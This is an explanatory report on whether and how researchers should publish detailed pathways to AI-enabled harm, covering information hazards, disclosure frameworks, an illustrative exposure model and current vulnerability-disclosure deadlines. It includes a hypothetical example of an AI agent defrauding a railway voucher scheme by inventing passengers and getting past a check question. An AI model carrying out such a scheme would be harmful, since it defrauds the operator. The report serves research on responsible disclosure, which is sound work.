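# When should safety researchers publish detailed pathways to AI-enabled harm?

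## What is a threat pathway, and what choices does a researcher have in publishing one?

Researchers on AI misuse study how people could use AI to cause serious harm, for instance by running frauds, breaking into computer systems or developing weapons, and how others could prevent it. They work at AI companies, universities, government institutes and non-profit groups. Some of these harms are already happening. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which over a hundred experts contributed, describes AI-generated material for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though systematic figures on how common it is remain scarce. Other harms have not happened yet, so researchers reason about them in advance by writing out, step by step, how they would come about. The resulting document could help people prevent the harm, but it could also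 help people cause it. Researchers in software security and biology have argued for decades over how much of such a document to publish. AI researchers came to the question later, and their customs are less settled.

### What counts as a threat pathway

A threat pathway is an account of the steps by which a person or group could go from intending serious harm to causing it. Regulators and companies use similar terms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (in the *AI Act Documents*) defines "systemic risk modelling" as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a model's risks might materialise. It avoids "threat modelling" because that term already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind uses that term in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), and asks who the threat actor is, which of the model's abilities they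 use, what they do with them and how much damage would follow.

Threat pathways vary a lot in how detailed they are. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) narrows a broad category of harm to attempts by a novice who has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spends more than two weeks trying. Meta's safety framework is less detailed, with scenarios that cover only an essential part of the full pathway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls this a weakness and suggests that Meta identify the individual steps with event trees or fault trees, which are diagrams that branch forward from a first event or backward from a final harm. Assessors therefore press companies for more detail, but that detail also makes a pathway more hazardous to publish.

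A threat pathway is a whole route to harm, though people often confuse it with a single software flaw. A flaw is a mistake in a particular program, which usually has an owner who can repair it. A pathway may involve several flaws or none, since plenty of fraud uses systems that work as their makers intended. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement among the large AI developers to tell one another about vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to them, and "capabilities of concern". Any of these could be part of a pathway, but none is a complete one.

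A threat pathway also differs from a measurement of what a model can do. Google DeepMind first describes plausible routes to harm, then builds test tasks that stand in for the abilities those routes require. A low score supports the argument that misuse is implausible, because the model lacks a necessary ability. A high score shows only that one obstacle is gone, and a lack of money, materials or patience might still stop an attacker.

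A researcher can also publish a general warning, which tells readers that a danger exists and what to do about it but doesn't describe the pathway. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and that the newer US "post-quantum" standards do not share them, and they urged everyone to move to those standards quickly. Constantin (2026) reported that neither company will publish its methods.

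### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the underlying problem its usual name, "information hazard." *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or lets someone cause it. The paper lists about thirty kinds, many of which, such as spoilers and embarrassment, are irrelevant here, but its classification of hazards by the form in which the information travels is useful.

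A *data hazard* lies in specific details. In a pub quiz, the answer sheet is an example because whoever holds it can win without knowing anything. An *idea hazard* lies in a general thought that needs no details, because the hearer can fill them in. An example is the remark that a team could send a member outside to phone a knowledgeable relative. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to something already public. Every player knows that phones work in the corridor, but a quizmaster who opens each round by asking people not to look up answers there draws attention to that way of cheating.

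Bostrom argues that drawing attention to a few potent ways to do harm helps an adversary, who would otherwise have to search through countless options for the best one. Repeating information may therefore be unsafe even if it is already public. The better defenders become at ranking their own weaknesses, the more useful that ranking is to an enemy. Clumsy suppression is also risky, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable.

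Experts disagree about how large attention hazards are in practice. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects the views of eleven biosecurity experts. One worries that merely acknowledging a possibility can inspire attackers, and recalls that in the early 1940s the possibility of an atomic bomb was itself a closely guarded secret. Another thinks the inspiration comes mostly from lurid stories, and that an honest account of the cost, the delays and the likelihood of getting caught puts people off. Neither expert offers data for these opinions. But if the second is even partly right, removing detail would not always reduce risk, because a short, alarming warning could do more harm than a longer, sober one.

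### One pathway at four levels of detail

Suppose a railway posts a five-pound voucher to any passenger who reports losing an umbrella on its trains. A researcher works out that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, could exploit the scheme. The researcher could write this up in four ways.

| Level of detail | What the text contains | What the railway gains | What a fraudster gains |
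|---|---|---|---|
| The danger exists | AI agents could defraud the umbrella scheme. | A reason to investigate and to find the money for it | A target they may have overlooked |
| The outline of the steps | The agent invents passengers, files a claim for each, gets past the railway's check question, then collects and sells the vouchers. | Signs to watch for, such as a jump in claims or vouchers on sale in bulk | A plan with a hole in the middle |
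| The hard step and how the agent overcomes it | The check question asks which colour of flag flew over the terminus that day. A gardening club posts a photograph of the flag every morning, and the agent looks there. | The exact thing to change | The missing piece |
| The working materials | The agent's instructions, the list of invented passengers, the claim letters and the code that sends them | A means of testing whether the repair holds | A finished tool that asks for almost no skill |

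Most of the difficulty is in the third row. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a dangerous project to a puzzle and argues that the pieces hardest to discover are the most hazardous to reveal, because they save the attacker the most work. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), which draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, takes the defender's perspective. It breaks attacks into stages and looks for the "bottleneck", a stage that is hard for the attacker and therefore gives the defender a better chance to disrupt the attack. The sentence about the flag is the most useful one to both attacker and defender.

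The levels of detail differ in how many defenders need to read them. Only the railway can change its check question, so a letter to the railway provides nearly all the defensive value of publishing the third level. Other companies with voucher schemes can learn most of what they need from the outline. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly thought that the structure of a risk model was often more useful to others than its exact values, which are more sensitive and transfer less well between settings. The case for a private letter is weaker if four hundred railways use the same question and nobody has a list of them. Whether publication favours the defender depends partly on who can fix the weakness and how fast.

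The fourth level matters most where attackers are numerous and unskilled. Lewis and colleagues point out that sharing an easy insight adds little risk when the adversaries are few and sophisticated, because they will probably find it themselves, whereas many in a large group of unsophisticated attackers never would. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, add that careless people are a risk as well as malicious ones, since they may try a published method out of curiosity, or pass it on, without understanding what it can do. In the umbrella case, a student might run the code as a joke and empty the voucher fund over a weekend.

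### The options

*Full disclosure* means immediately publishing all the details, whether or not a fix exists. The railway learns about the flag when everyone else does. With *private notice to defenders*, the researcher writes to the railway and publishes nothing. With *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the researcher first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. An *embargo* is the agreed period in which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret. When Anthropic described the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the details of over 99% of the software flaws the model had found, because nobody had patched them yet.

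*Redaction* means publishing a work with specified details removed. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how fragile AI search is when it relies on public posts, reports its measurements but omits the templates that a manipulator could use directly. The EU code similarly asks companies to publish summaries of their risk reports with some details removed. Companies may remove details to protect safeguards or commercial information, so an outsider may not be able to tell why something was removed.

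*Managed access* means giving sensitive material only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. The material can be a model, such as Mythos Preview, which roughly 50 organisations received, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). It can also be a document. The workshop participants favoured sharing broad findings widely, but detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies.

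*Staged release* means publishing in steps and watching for misuse before taking the next one. The researcher might issue the bare warning in January and the outline in May if the railway has received no unusual claims. How well this works depends on how well misuse can be detected. Successful fraud tends to be quiet, and by the time anyone notices a rise in claims, the earlier stage is already public.

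*Silence* means telling nobody. Bostrom mentions a milder relative, which is to put less effort into discovering such things to begin with.

A researcher can add a *hash commitment* to any choice short of full publication. The researcher runs the withheld document through a mathematical function that yields a short code, and publishes the code. If the document is too long or too random to guess, nobody can feasibly recover it from the code, but anyone who later receives it can recompute the code and confirm that the document existed when the code was published and has not changed since. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these codes with 7,349 entries for software flaws. Each entry at first contains only the code and a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings and the discovery date once it has reported the flaw to the software's maintainers, and adds the project's name and the type of bug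 only when the disclosure window closes.

Researchers often combine these options. In the cryptography case, the two companies privately notified the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and then issued a public warning at the lowest level of detail.

### Why publication is final and silence is not

A researcher who withholds a threat pathway can still publish it later, but publication is irreversible because readers and archives have copies and other authors have built on the work. Managed access is partly irreversible too, since any one recipient can leak the pathway.

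A published text can also become more dangerous after its release. Crawford and colleagues give the example of the smallpox genome. Scientists put it online when nobody could build an organism from a sequence, and cheap DNA synthesis arrived later. An expert whom 80,000 Hours interviewed recalls that a 2004 report from the US National Academies recommended making all pathogen sequences public. The expert thinks this advice no longer holds, but does not know what anyone can do about the sequences already published. The risk of publishing therefore depends on future technology as well as on present attackers.

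This asymmetry is a reason to publish less at first and add more later, but only up to a point. Delay is useful when the researcher expects to learn something from it, such as whether a fix is possible or whether criminals already know the method. Otherwise it has only drawbacks. A researcher who stays silent can still publish later, but that won't undo harm that a timely warning would have prevented. The researcher may also lose control of the timing through *independent rediscovery*, when someone else finds the same thing without having read the original work. Lewis and colleagues warn that trying to impose secrecy after word has spread can publicise the information further. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that every restriction carry a date or condition for reconsidering it, which would at least stop a temporary silence from becoming permanent through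 neglect.

### Why publish at all, and what AI changes

The most obvious reason to publish a threat pathway is to warn people and put pressure on whoever could fix the vulnerability. A biosecurity expert in the 80,000 Hours collection had studied the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and chose to publicise the risk because policy solutions existed and governments were paying too little attention. The expert said such vulnerabilities "usually don't fix themselves".

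Publication also lets other people check the work. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because, they said, no antitoxin worked against it. Lewis and colleagues report that when other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, their results contradicted the claim. Another of the biosecurity experts suspects that the field's confidential threat models contain severe mistakes that nobody outside can point out. Researchers also have a career incentive to publish whatever the risk, because universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished papers.

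AI changes the calculation in at least two ways. First, one pathway may involve many models. The umbrella fraud would work with any sufficiently capable agent, so there is no single developer to notify and no single patch. Second, the best fix may be up to a railway that has never considered AI.

What researchers publish also reaches AI models, because developers train them on text from the internet and AI search tools retrieve and cite public posts. Evaluators can put a "canary string", a distinctive marker, in a document so that developers can filter the text out of training data, but this works only if developers honour it. Older protections are weakening too. Lewis and colleagues suggested that specialist jargon and unwritten laboratory know-how keep some published work out of amateur hands, but conceded that this might not last as science became more accessible. The expert who publicised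 horsepox reasoned similarly that people without the skill to use a new idea would find it very hard to exploit. This assumes that readers must supply the skill themselves, but in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

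## When does publication help defenders more than attackers?

In the umbrella example, the answer depended partly on who could fix the weakness and how fast. Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy counsellor in the Clinton administration, worked out a more general answer for computer and military security in 2004. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, did the same for AI research in 2020.

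### Swire's model

Swire's 2004 article reconciles two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, because outsiders who can inspect a system will find its flaws and help fix them. Military planners say loose lips sink ships. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of the article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, any disclosure may help attackers by revealing a weakness they would have missed, and may help defenders by showing them a repair or alerting more of them to the weakness. The two effects vary independently, which gives four cases.

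| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: program code that anyone can inspect and improve | Information sharing: leads that one security agency passes to another |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: facts that both sides can already look up | Military: the position of a minefield |

Most detailed threat pathways belong in the information-sharing category, because a fraudster can exploit the same details that a railway needs to fix the weakness. Ideally, the researcher would tell everyone who can use the information for defence and nobody else. An army can come close to this, since it can recognise its own people and order them to change their defences. Swire thinks publication helps defenders more when they are a large number of outsiders, when no channel reaches them without also reaching attackers, and when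 nobody has the authority to order a repair.

A secret's value to the defender depends on five variables: how well the hidden defence works against a first attack, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each, how much they tell one another, and how much the defender can change the defence before the next attack. Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, illustrates these with a pit covered in leaves. The first trespasser probably falls in, but one who survives will walk around the pit next time and may tell friends where it is. The owner can regain the advantage by filling in the pit overnight and digging another elsewhere. An intruder can pass a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists, however, so secrecy about surveillance remains useful even against repeated attacks.

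Judged by these variables, secrecy tends to protect computers poorly. The draft cites a US military report of over 10,000 attacks a month on military systems. The draft also describes a hypothetical program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make the program freeze permanently. A burglar with only one attempt would probably fail, but a hacker with plenty of copies of the program can try each route in turn and post the working one online.

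By the same reasoning, secrecy protects against some threat pathways for longer than others. Anyone can file a false umbrella claim, see what happens and try again the next day, so keeping that fraud secret protects the railway only briefly. Secrecy lasts longer if each attempt is expensive and failure leads to arrest.

Swire's interviews with security experts also suggested that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were "script kiddies", who followed other people's instructions and could not work out what had gone wrong if a step failed. Swire concluded that it can make sense to wait for a repair before announcing a flaw. He also described how the security expert Richard Smith publicised flaws in abstract terms that professionals could understand but most hackers could not use to reconstruct the attack. In the umbrella example, this would mean publishing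 the outline and leaving out the flag.

Swire posted the 2004 paper to a mailing list of security practitioners, some of whom disliked it. Dave Aitel, one of the critics, remarked that anyone can run a program as many times as they need to attack it. Swire replied that this supported the paper's central point, since easy repetition defeats secrecy. Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, answered that they meant different things by "attack". Someone looking for flaws in a program usually runs it on their own machine, without attacking anybody. Aitel also complained that the paper never defines an "effective" defence in a way anyone could test. This is harder to answer, because the model's variables are only high or low, with no numbers attached.

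The values are also hard to estimate. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) argues this about attackers' learning, and warns that defenders who underestimate it will wrongly assume that secrecy will protect them for weeks. Defenders can see what circulates in public but have little idea how well the underground market in attack methods works. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard, and added that if attackers need only adequate information, because they can keep trying until something works, there is less reason to withhold it.

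*Security by Obscurity*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that cryptographers keep secrets too, but choose ones that are easy to replace. If a password leaks, its owner can pick another. By this standard, a threat pathway is a bad secret to depend on, because after a leak the only remedy is to change whatever made the pathway work.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

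Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a piece of research will increase or reduce its misuse. On the attackers' side, they first consider "counterfactual possession", which is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. They exclude the popular argument that another research group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned like this, all of them would publish, so a researcher should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

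Publication helps attackers only if they can absorb and apply the research. This depends on whether they read and understand such work, and on how much money and additional knowledge they would need to use it. Defensive research can help attackers too, because the design of a detection system may reveal how to evade it.

Together, these factors imply that publication most helps attackers of middling ability, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The least capable can't use the research, and the most capable would have made the same discoveries themselves. The zone depends on what is published. A deep insight most helps skilled people who could not quite have reached it, and finished code most helps those with little skill. A trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, help people who could not afford to train it.

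Defenders may also know the content already. Warning them about a technology's one obvious misuse adds nothing, but revealing one weakness among thousands of hidden ones may be well worth it. Defenders have to absorb and apply the research as well, and three further factors apply only to them: how many more people will start looking for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. A website's owner can impose a change centrally, while other solutions need action from millions of people, who may not bother.

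Software flaws are often easy to fix, which favours publishing them. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in the master-key systems of large buildings, which a researcher published in 2003. Someone with an ordinary key could use it to work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys in each building. Uranium enrichment is a more extreme case, because a published centrifuge design helps a country build bombs but doesn't help its neighbours build better shelters.

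The framework covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the other benefits of open science, so research that fails its test might still be worth publishing.

### Did AI research borrow its norms from the wrong field?

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to an argument over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. OpenAI described the policy in the language of computer security, and its critics drew on the same field to argue for openness. The critics said that malicious people could easily build their own version, that defenders needed to study the attack, and that obscurity doesn't work. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that these are often good arguments about software, but they object that each depends on facts about software, and that AI researchers had adopted the conclusions without checking whether those facts held for AI.

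They thought many of the weaknesses that AI exploits could not be patched, because AI can imitate people and so often takes advantage of ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice. That habit is useful and very hard to give up. Telling the public to be more suspicious may also lead people to stop believing things that are true.

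Automatic detection gives defenders only limited help. The researchers who built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, found that articles that had passed a detector's filter were harder to detect afterwards unless the detector could train on many of them. A detector for fake voices might have to monitor private calls, and would sometimes flag real voices. Shevlane and Dafoe also expected that the defenders would often be large technology companies with many AI researchers, who would learn little from a publication. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

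In 2026 this argument still holds up well for fraud and impersonation, because it is as hard to stop people from trusting a familiar voice as it was in 2020.

When a model such as Claude Mythos Preview finds a flaw in a program, somebody usually owns the program and can repair it, so the norms of computer security apply directly. But the conditions behind those norms have changed. In an abstract reproduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), Melissa Hathaway argues that AI has shifted the balance between finding flaws and fixing them, and that old systems which no longer receive updates add to the danger. The backlog of unpatched flaws found by Mythos Preview is an example of this shift. So even where the comparison with software is apt, it gives less reason than it did in 2020 to expect publication to help defenders.

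Weaknesses in AI models themselves fall in between. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once, much as a website's owner can. Nobody can do this for weights that people have already downloaded.

AI also moves the Goldilocks zone. If a model can turn the outline of a method into working code, people with very little skill can apply research they couldn't have used before. If the model can discover the method unaided, they no longer need the publication. Publication therefore adds most to the danger while widely available models can carry out an idea but not come up with it. The length of this period will vary by subject, and a researcher could check whether it has ended by asking a current model to find the pathway without hints.

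### An illustrative model of exposure

Neither framework shows how to weigh a quick fix against a likely rediscovery. A simple calculation can do this, but its inputs are invented, so only comparisons between its results are informative. It covers a period of Y = 5 years and counts the years of exposure, which are those in which at least one attacker knows a pathway and can still use it.

Suppose first that the researcher tells nobody. Attackers make the discovery independently at an average rate of *r* times a year, so the chance that none of them has done so after *t* years is e^(−rt). Adding up these chances over the whole period gives the expected time before the first rediscovery, (1 − e^(−rY))/r. Nobody is working on a fix, so the rest of the period is exposed:

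Secrecy: Y − (1 − e^(−rY))/r

With immediate publication, which is full disclosure, attackers know the pathway from the first day. Exposure is total until a fix arrives at time *T*, and the fix then removes a share *c* of it:

Immediate publication: T + (1 − c)(Y − T)

With private notice followed by publication, a form of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, attackers have to rediscover the pathway for themselves until the fix is ready, and after that everyone knows:

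Private notice, then publication: T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r + (1 − c)(Y − T)

The researcher could also notify defenders and never publish. Exposure before *T* is then the same as under private notice with later publication. After *T*, exposure is the level under secrecy, reduced by the share *c*.

The software case below assumes one rediscovery every five years on average (r = 0.2) and a fix within three months (T = 0.25) that removes 90% of the exposure (c = 0.9). The hard-to-fix case, which might involve a social habit, assumes one rediscovery every twenty years on average (r = 0.05) and a fix that takes three years to find (T = 3) and removes only 20% of the exposure (c = 0.2).

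| Years of exposure out of five | Software case | Hard-to-fix case |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 1.84 | 0.58 |
| Immediate publication | 0.73 | 4.60 |
| Private notice, then publication | 0.48 | 1.81 |
| Private notice, no publication | 0.19 | 0.50 |

Immediate publication beats secrecy in the software case but is about eight times worse than secrecy in the hard-to-fix case. Both results hold over a wide range of rediscovery rates. With the software values for *T* and *c*, publishing at once is better as long as attackers rediscover the flaw more than about once every sixteen years. In the hard-to-fix case, they would have to rediscover it more than about two and a half times a year for immediate publication to be better.

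Private notice without publication does best in both columns, but this result depends on the assumption that a fix has the same reach whether or not anyone announces the problem. In practice, people may not install an update or change a procedure unless they know why it matters. In the software case, if a quiet fix removes less than about 74% of the exposure, instead of 90%, it is better to publish once the fix is ready. Swire's draft also points out that if millions of people must apply a quiet fix, the secret will probably leak.

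### How AI changes r, T and c

AI probably raises *r*, since attackers can use models to search for weaknesses just as defenders can. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, separately discovered cryptographic weaknesses at close to the same time. AI could shorten *T* by helping to write repairs, or lengthen it by finding so many weaknesses that the people who check and install repairs can't keep up. Hathaway's call for investment in automated repair amounts to a proposal to shorten *T*. The share *c* falls if many systems no longer receive updates or if the weakness is in model weights that people have already downloaded.

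In the next table the rate of rediscovery is ten times higher than before. Two of the rows change the fix as well.

| Years of exposure out of five | Secrecy | Immediate publication | Private notice, then publication | Private notice, no publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, r = 2 | 4.50 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Software, r = 2, and the fix takes a year | 4.50 | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Hard to fix, r = 0.5 | 3.16 | 4.60 | 3.05 | 2.82 |
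| Hard to fix, r = 0.5, with a better fix (T = 1, c = 0.8) | 3.16 | 1.80 | 1.01 | 0.80 |

Faster rediscovery makes secrecy almost useless for software. In the hard-to-fix case, the options differ less because attackers will probably learn the pathway whatever the researcher does. Exposure falls substantially only in the last row, where the fix improves. For hard-to-fix pathways, work on defences may matter more than the decision about publication.

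The faster others rediscover a flaw, the less time a researcher should also allow a slow defender to fix it. Suppose a software owner would fix a flaw within three months if it were published immediately, but would take longer if told privately. Telling the owner privately is still the better choice if the fix takes up to about 2.3 years at the original rate of rediscovery, or up to about eight months at the higher rate.

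The higher rate might not last. Clive Robinson, commenting below the post on Hathaway's article, expects the surge to subside because models are mostly finding minor variations on known kinds of flaw, which companies had neglected for decades. If he is right, *r* will fall once programmers have cleared the backlog. The cryptographic weaknesses count against this view, since they are in mathematics that experts had studied closely. Another commenter notes that openly available models trail the best proprietary ones by 6 to 24 months, which suggests that attackers' *r* rises in steps, as each generation of abilities becomes available to anyone.

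### What the model omits

The calculation assumes that an attacker who knows a pathway will use it. Publication may also create an attention hazard by drawing in people who would otherwise never have considered the attack. If it does, the tables understate the harm.

The tables use the same *T* whether the researcher writes privately or publishes, which leaves out the effect of public pressure. If the owner ignores private letters, *T* never arrives and private notice gives the same result as secrecy. The owner may act only under the threat of publication.

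Swire observes that a high wall can discourage an army that sees it from a distance, and news of strong defences may deter other attackers too. Shostack + Friends Blog (2013) lists deterrence as the first advantage of revealing the attacks a defender has detected, along with the tools used. It recommends keeping a random 20 to 50% of the attacks secret and revealing the rest only after the clean-up, so that attackers can't tell exactly what the defender has noticed. This applies more readily to attacks that have already happened than to hypothetical pathways.

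The researcher has to guess *r*, *T* and *c*, and may be wrong about whether the pathway works at all. Other scientists can correct such mistakes only if they can see the work. People with an interest in the answer may also choose convenient values. Swire argues in a draft that companies with monopoly power and government agencies both tend to keep more secret than is good for everyone else, and either could use a low estimate of *r* to justify this secrecy.

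These figures give equal weight to a year in which one foreign intelligence service knows a pathway and a year in which every petty criminal does. In the hard-to-fix case, the 0.58 years under secrecy would mostly involve the few attackers able to find the pathway themselves, while the 4.6 years after publication would involve everyone able to follow it. The true gap is wider than the calculated one if unskilled people could carry out the attack, and narrower if only a few sophisticated groups could.

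An attacker may also be able to do more damage in a year when a weakness is secret than in a year after it is published. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, points out that an attacker who finds a secret weakness and hides the discovery can exploit it at will. After publication, defenders at least know what to watch for, even if they have no fix.

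## How does vulnerability research decide what to publish and when?

Security researchers have disagreed for years about how long to wait for a vendor (the company or project that makes the software) before publishing a flaw. Some favoured full disclosure, often with an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). Others stayed quiet until the vendor was ready, however long that took. Many now practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure with a fixed deadline, which means they report the flaw privately to the vendor and set a date for publishing it.

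CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws, adopted such a deadline in October 2000. Luening (2000) reported for CNET that it had not previously disclosed flaws that vendors left unfixed. CERT/CC (2000) told a mailing list of security researchers that it would now publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. The dispute continued, and Government Technology quoted Allan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, as saying that the bad guys "don't need 45 days". CERT/CC also opposed publishing exploits because, in its experience, far fewer people benefited from them than were harmed by attackers using them.

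Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, later made 90 days the best-known deadline. For over a decade, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. From 2021, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch came out to give users time to install it. In an example from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor releases a patch on day 47 and the details come out on day 77. A vendor that needed slightly longer could ask for another 14 days, but if there was still no patch, Project Zero published the details anyway.

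Vendors mostly met the 90-day deadline set by Google's Project Zero. Of the 1,927 flaws Project Zero counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day extension. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are Google's own figures and have no comparison group. Google also concedes that some vendors prioritized its reports over flaws that other people had reported without a deadline.

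Project Zero argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws gave attackers little help. A practical attack often needs a chain of several flaws, and a report usually described only one. Anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have built an attack without the report. Few attackers were in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, skilled enough to use the report but not skilled enough to do without it. But the argument assumes that the remaining work is hard, and AI models have since made much of it easier.

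### Why a deadline makes vendors repair faster

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, models how deadlines affect when a vendor releases a patch. Working faster costs the vendor more, but delay exposes customers to attack. Because the vendor bears only part of its customers' losses, it usually waits longer than is best for everyone. A deadline makes waiting more expensive, because any attacker can read about the flaw once it is published. Until then, delay hurts customers only if an attacker has already found the flaw.

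A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a patch that takes *t* days costs the vendor K/t dollars, so that waiting one more day saves about K/t². Attackers who know the flaw cost customers *L* dollars a day, and the vendor bears a share *s* of this. If attackers rediscover the flaw at a daily rate *r*, one more day of waiting costs the vendor:

Before publication: sL(1 − e^(−rt))

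After publication: sL

The vendor releases the patch once waiting costs more than it saves. In the table below, *K* is $9 million, so a patch costs $100,000 if the vendor takes 90 days and $300,000 if it takes 30. Customers lose $20,000 for each day of exposure, the vendor bears 10% of that, and rediscovery takes five years on average.

| Deadline | Vendor releases the patch | Days for which the flaw is public and unfixed |
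|---|---|---|
| None | Day 206 | 0 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 0 |
| 60 days | Day 67 | 7 |
| 30 days | Day 67 | 37 |

If the vendor bore all the losses itself and had no deadline, it would release the patch on about day 95. A 90-day deadline leads to a release close to that date. A 60-day deadline brings the patch forward only to day 67, because each day earlier than that would cost the vendor more than the $2,000 a day it loses after publication. A 30-day deadline doesn't bring the patch forward any further, and leaves customers exposed for longer.

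Faster rediscovery makes a short deadline more desirable but doesn't make vendors any more likely to meet it. If rediscovery became ten times faster, the best date for the patch would move from day 95 to about day 45, but a vendor with a 45-day deadline would still take 67 days. The vendor would finish by day 30 only if repairs cost a fifth as much or if it had to bear half of its customers' losses.

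Arora, Telang and Xu also found that giving a vendor more time does not always produce a better patch. Their model fits a company that has money to spend and could lose customers. Much open-source software depends on volunteers who may have neither customers nor money, so a deadline gives them less reason to hurry than it gives a company, and it doesn't give them the resources to work faster.

### Announcing a flaw without describing it

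A patch protects people only once they install it. When a chip company repairs a driver, phone makers still have to build the repair into their own updates, and they may not know it is urgent. To shorten this delay, Tim Willis of Project Zero announced a trial in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline would expire. It would withhold all technical details until then. Willis argued that the early notice would not help attackers, since everyone already assumes complex software has flaws.

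In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that an announcement that doesn't indicate severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products.

The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero listed 44 flaws awaiting a fix and six that had passed their deadline. Five of the six were in Google's own Pixel phones or Android, so Google was disclosing its own delays. Vendors had dealt with another 57 reports from 2026. For 46 of these, Project Zero did not know when the fix first protected a user's device, although it had hoped the trial would make this easier to track.

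The trial's original rationale also applies to fewer of the flaws now. Willis had said that only a minority of vendors had no other companies downstream, and accepted that early notice might bring those vendors unwelcome attention. But 33 of the 44 pending flaws were in software from Apple, which delivers updates directly to its users. For these flaws, an early announcement mostly adds public pressure. It may also help attackers more than it did in 2025, since they can use an AI model to search the named product for the flaw.

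### The deadlines of 2026 and 2027

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines, three days apart. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that AI has made it more likely that several people, including malicious ones, will find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the same reason and adds that models can now help write the fixes.

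| | CERT/CC | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier deadline | 45 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| New deadline | No change | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, for reports from 1 January 2027 |
| Wait between patch and full details | No fixed wait | Previously 30 days, now none | Previously 45 days, now usually 30 |
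| Flaws already under attack | May publish earlier | 7 days | 7 days |

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45 days that it set in 2000, which will soon be longer than Anthropic's limit for serious flaws.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* leaves the company a good deal of discretion. It allows a 14-day extension if a vendor is making progress, or seven more days if the flaw is under attack. If a patch comes out before the deadline, Anthropic aims to share some details then and the full technical account 30 days later. It may shorten that wait if the details are already public or would help defenders stop an attack, and lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to install. If an open-source project's maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, down from 30 previously, Anthropic will try an outside coordinator.

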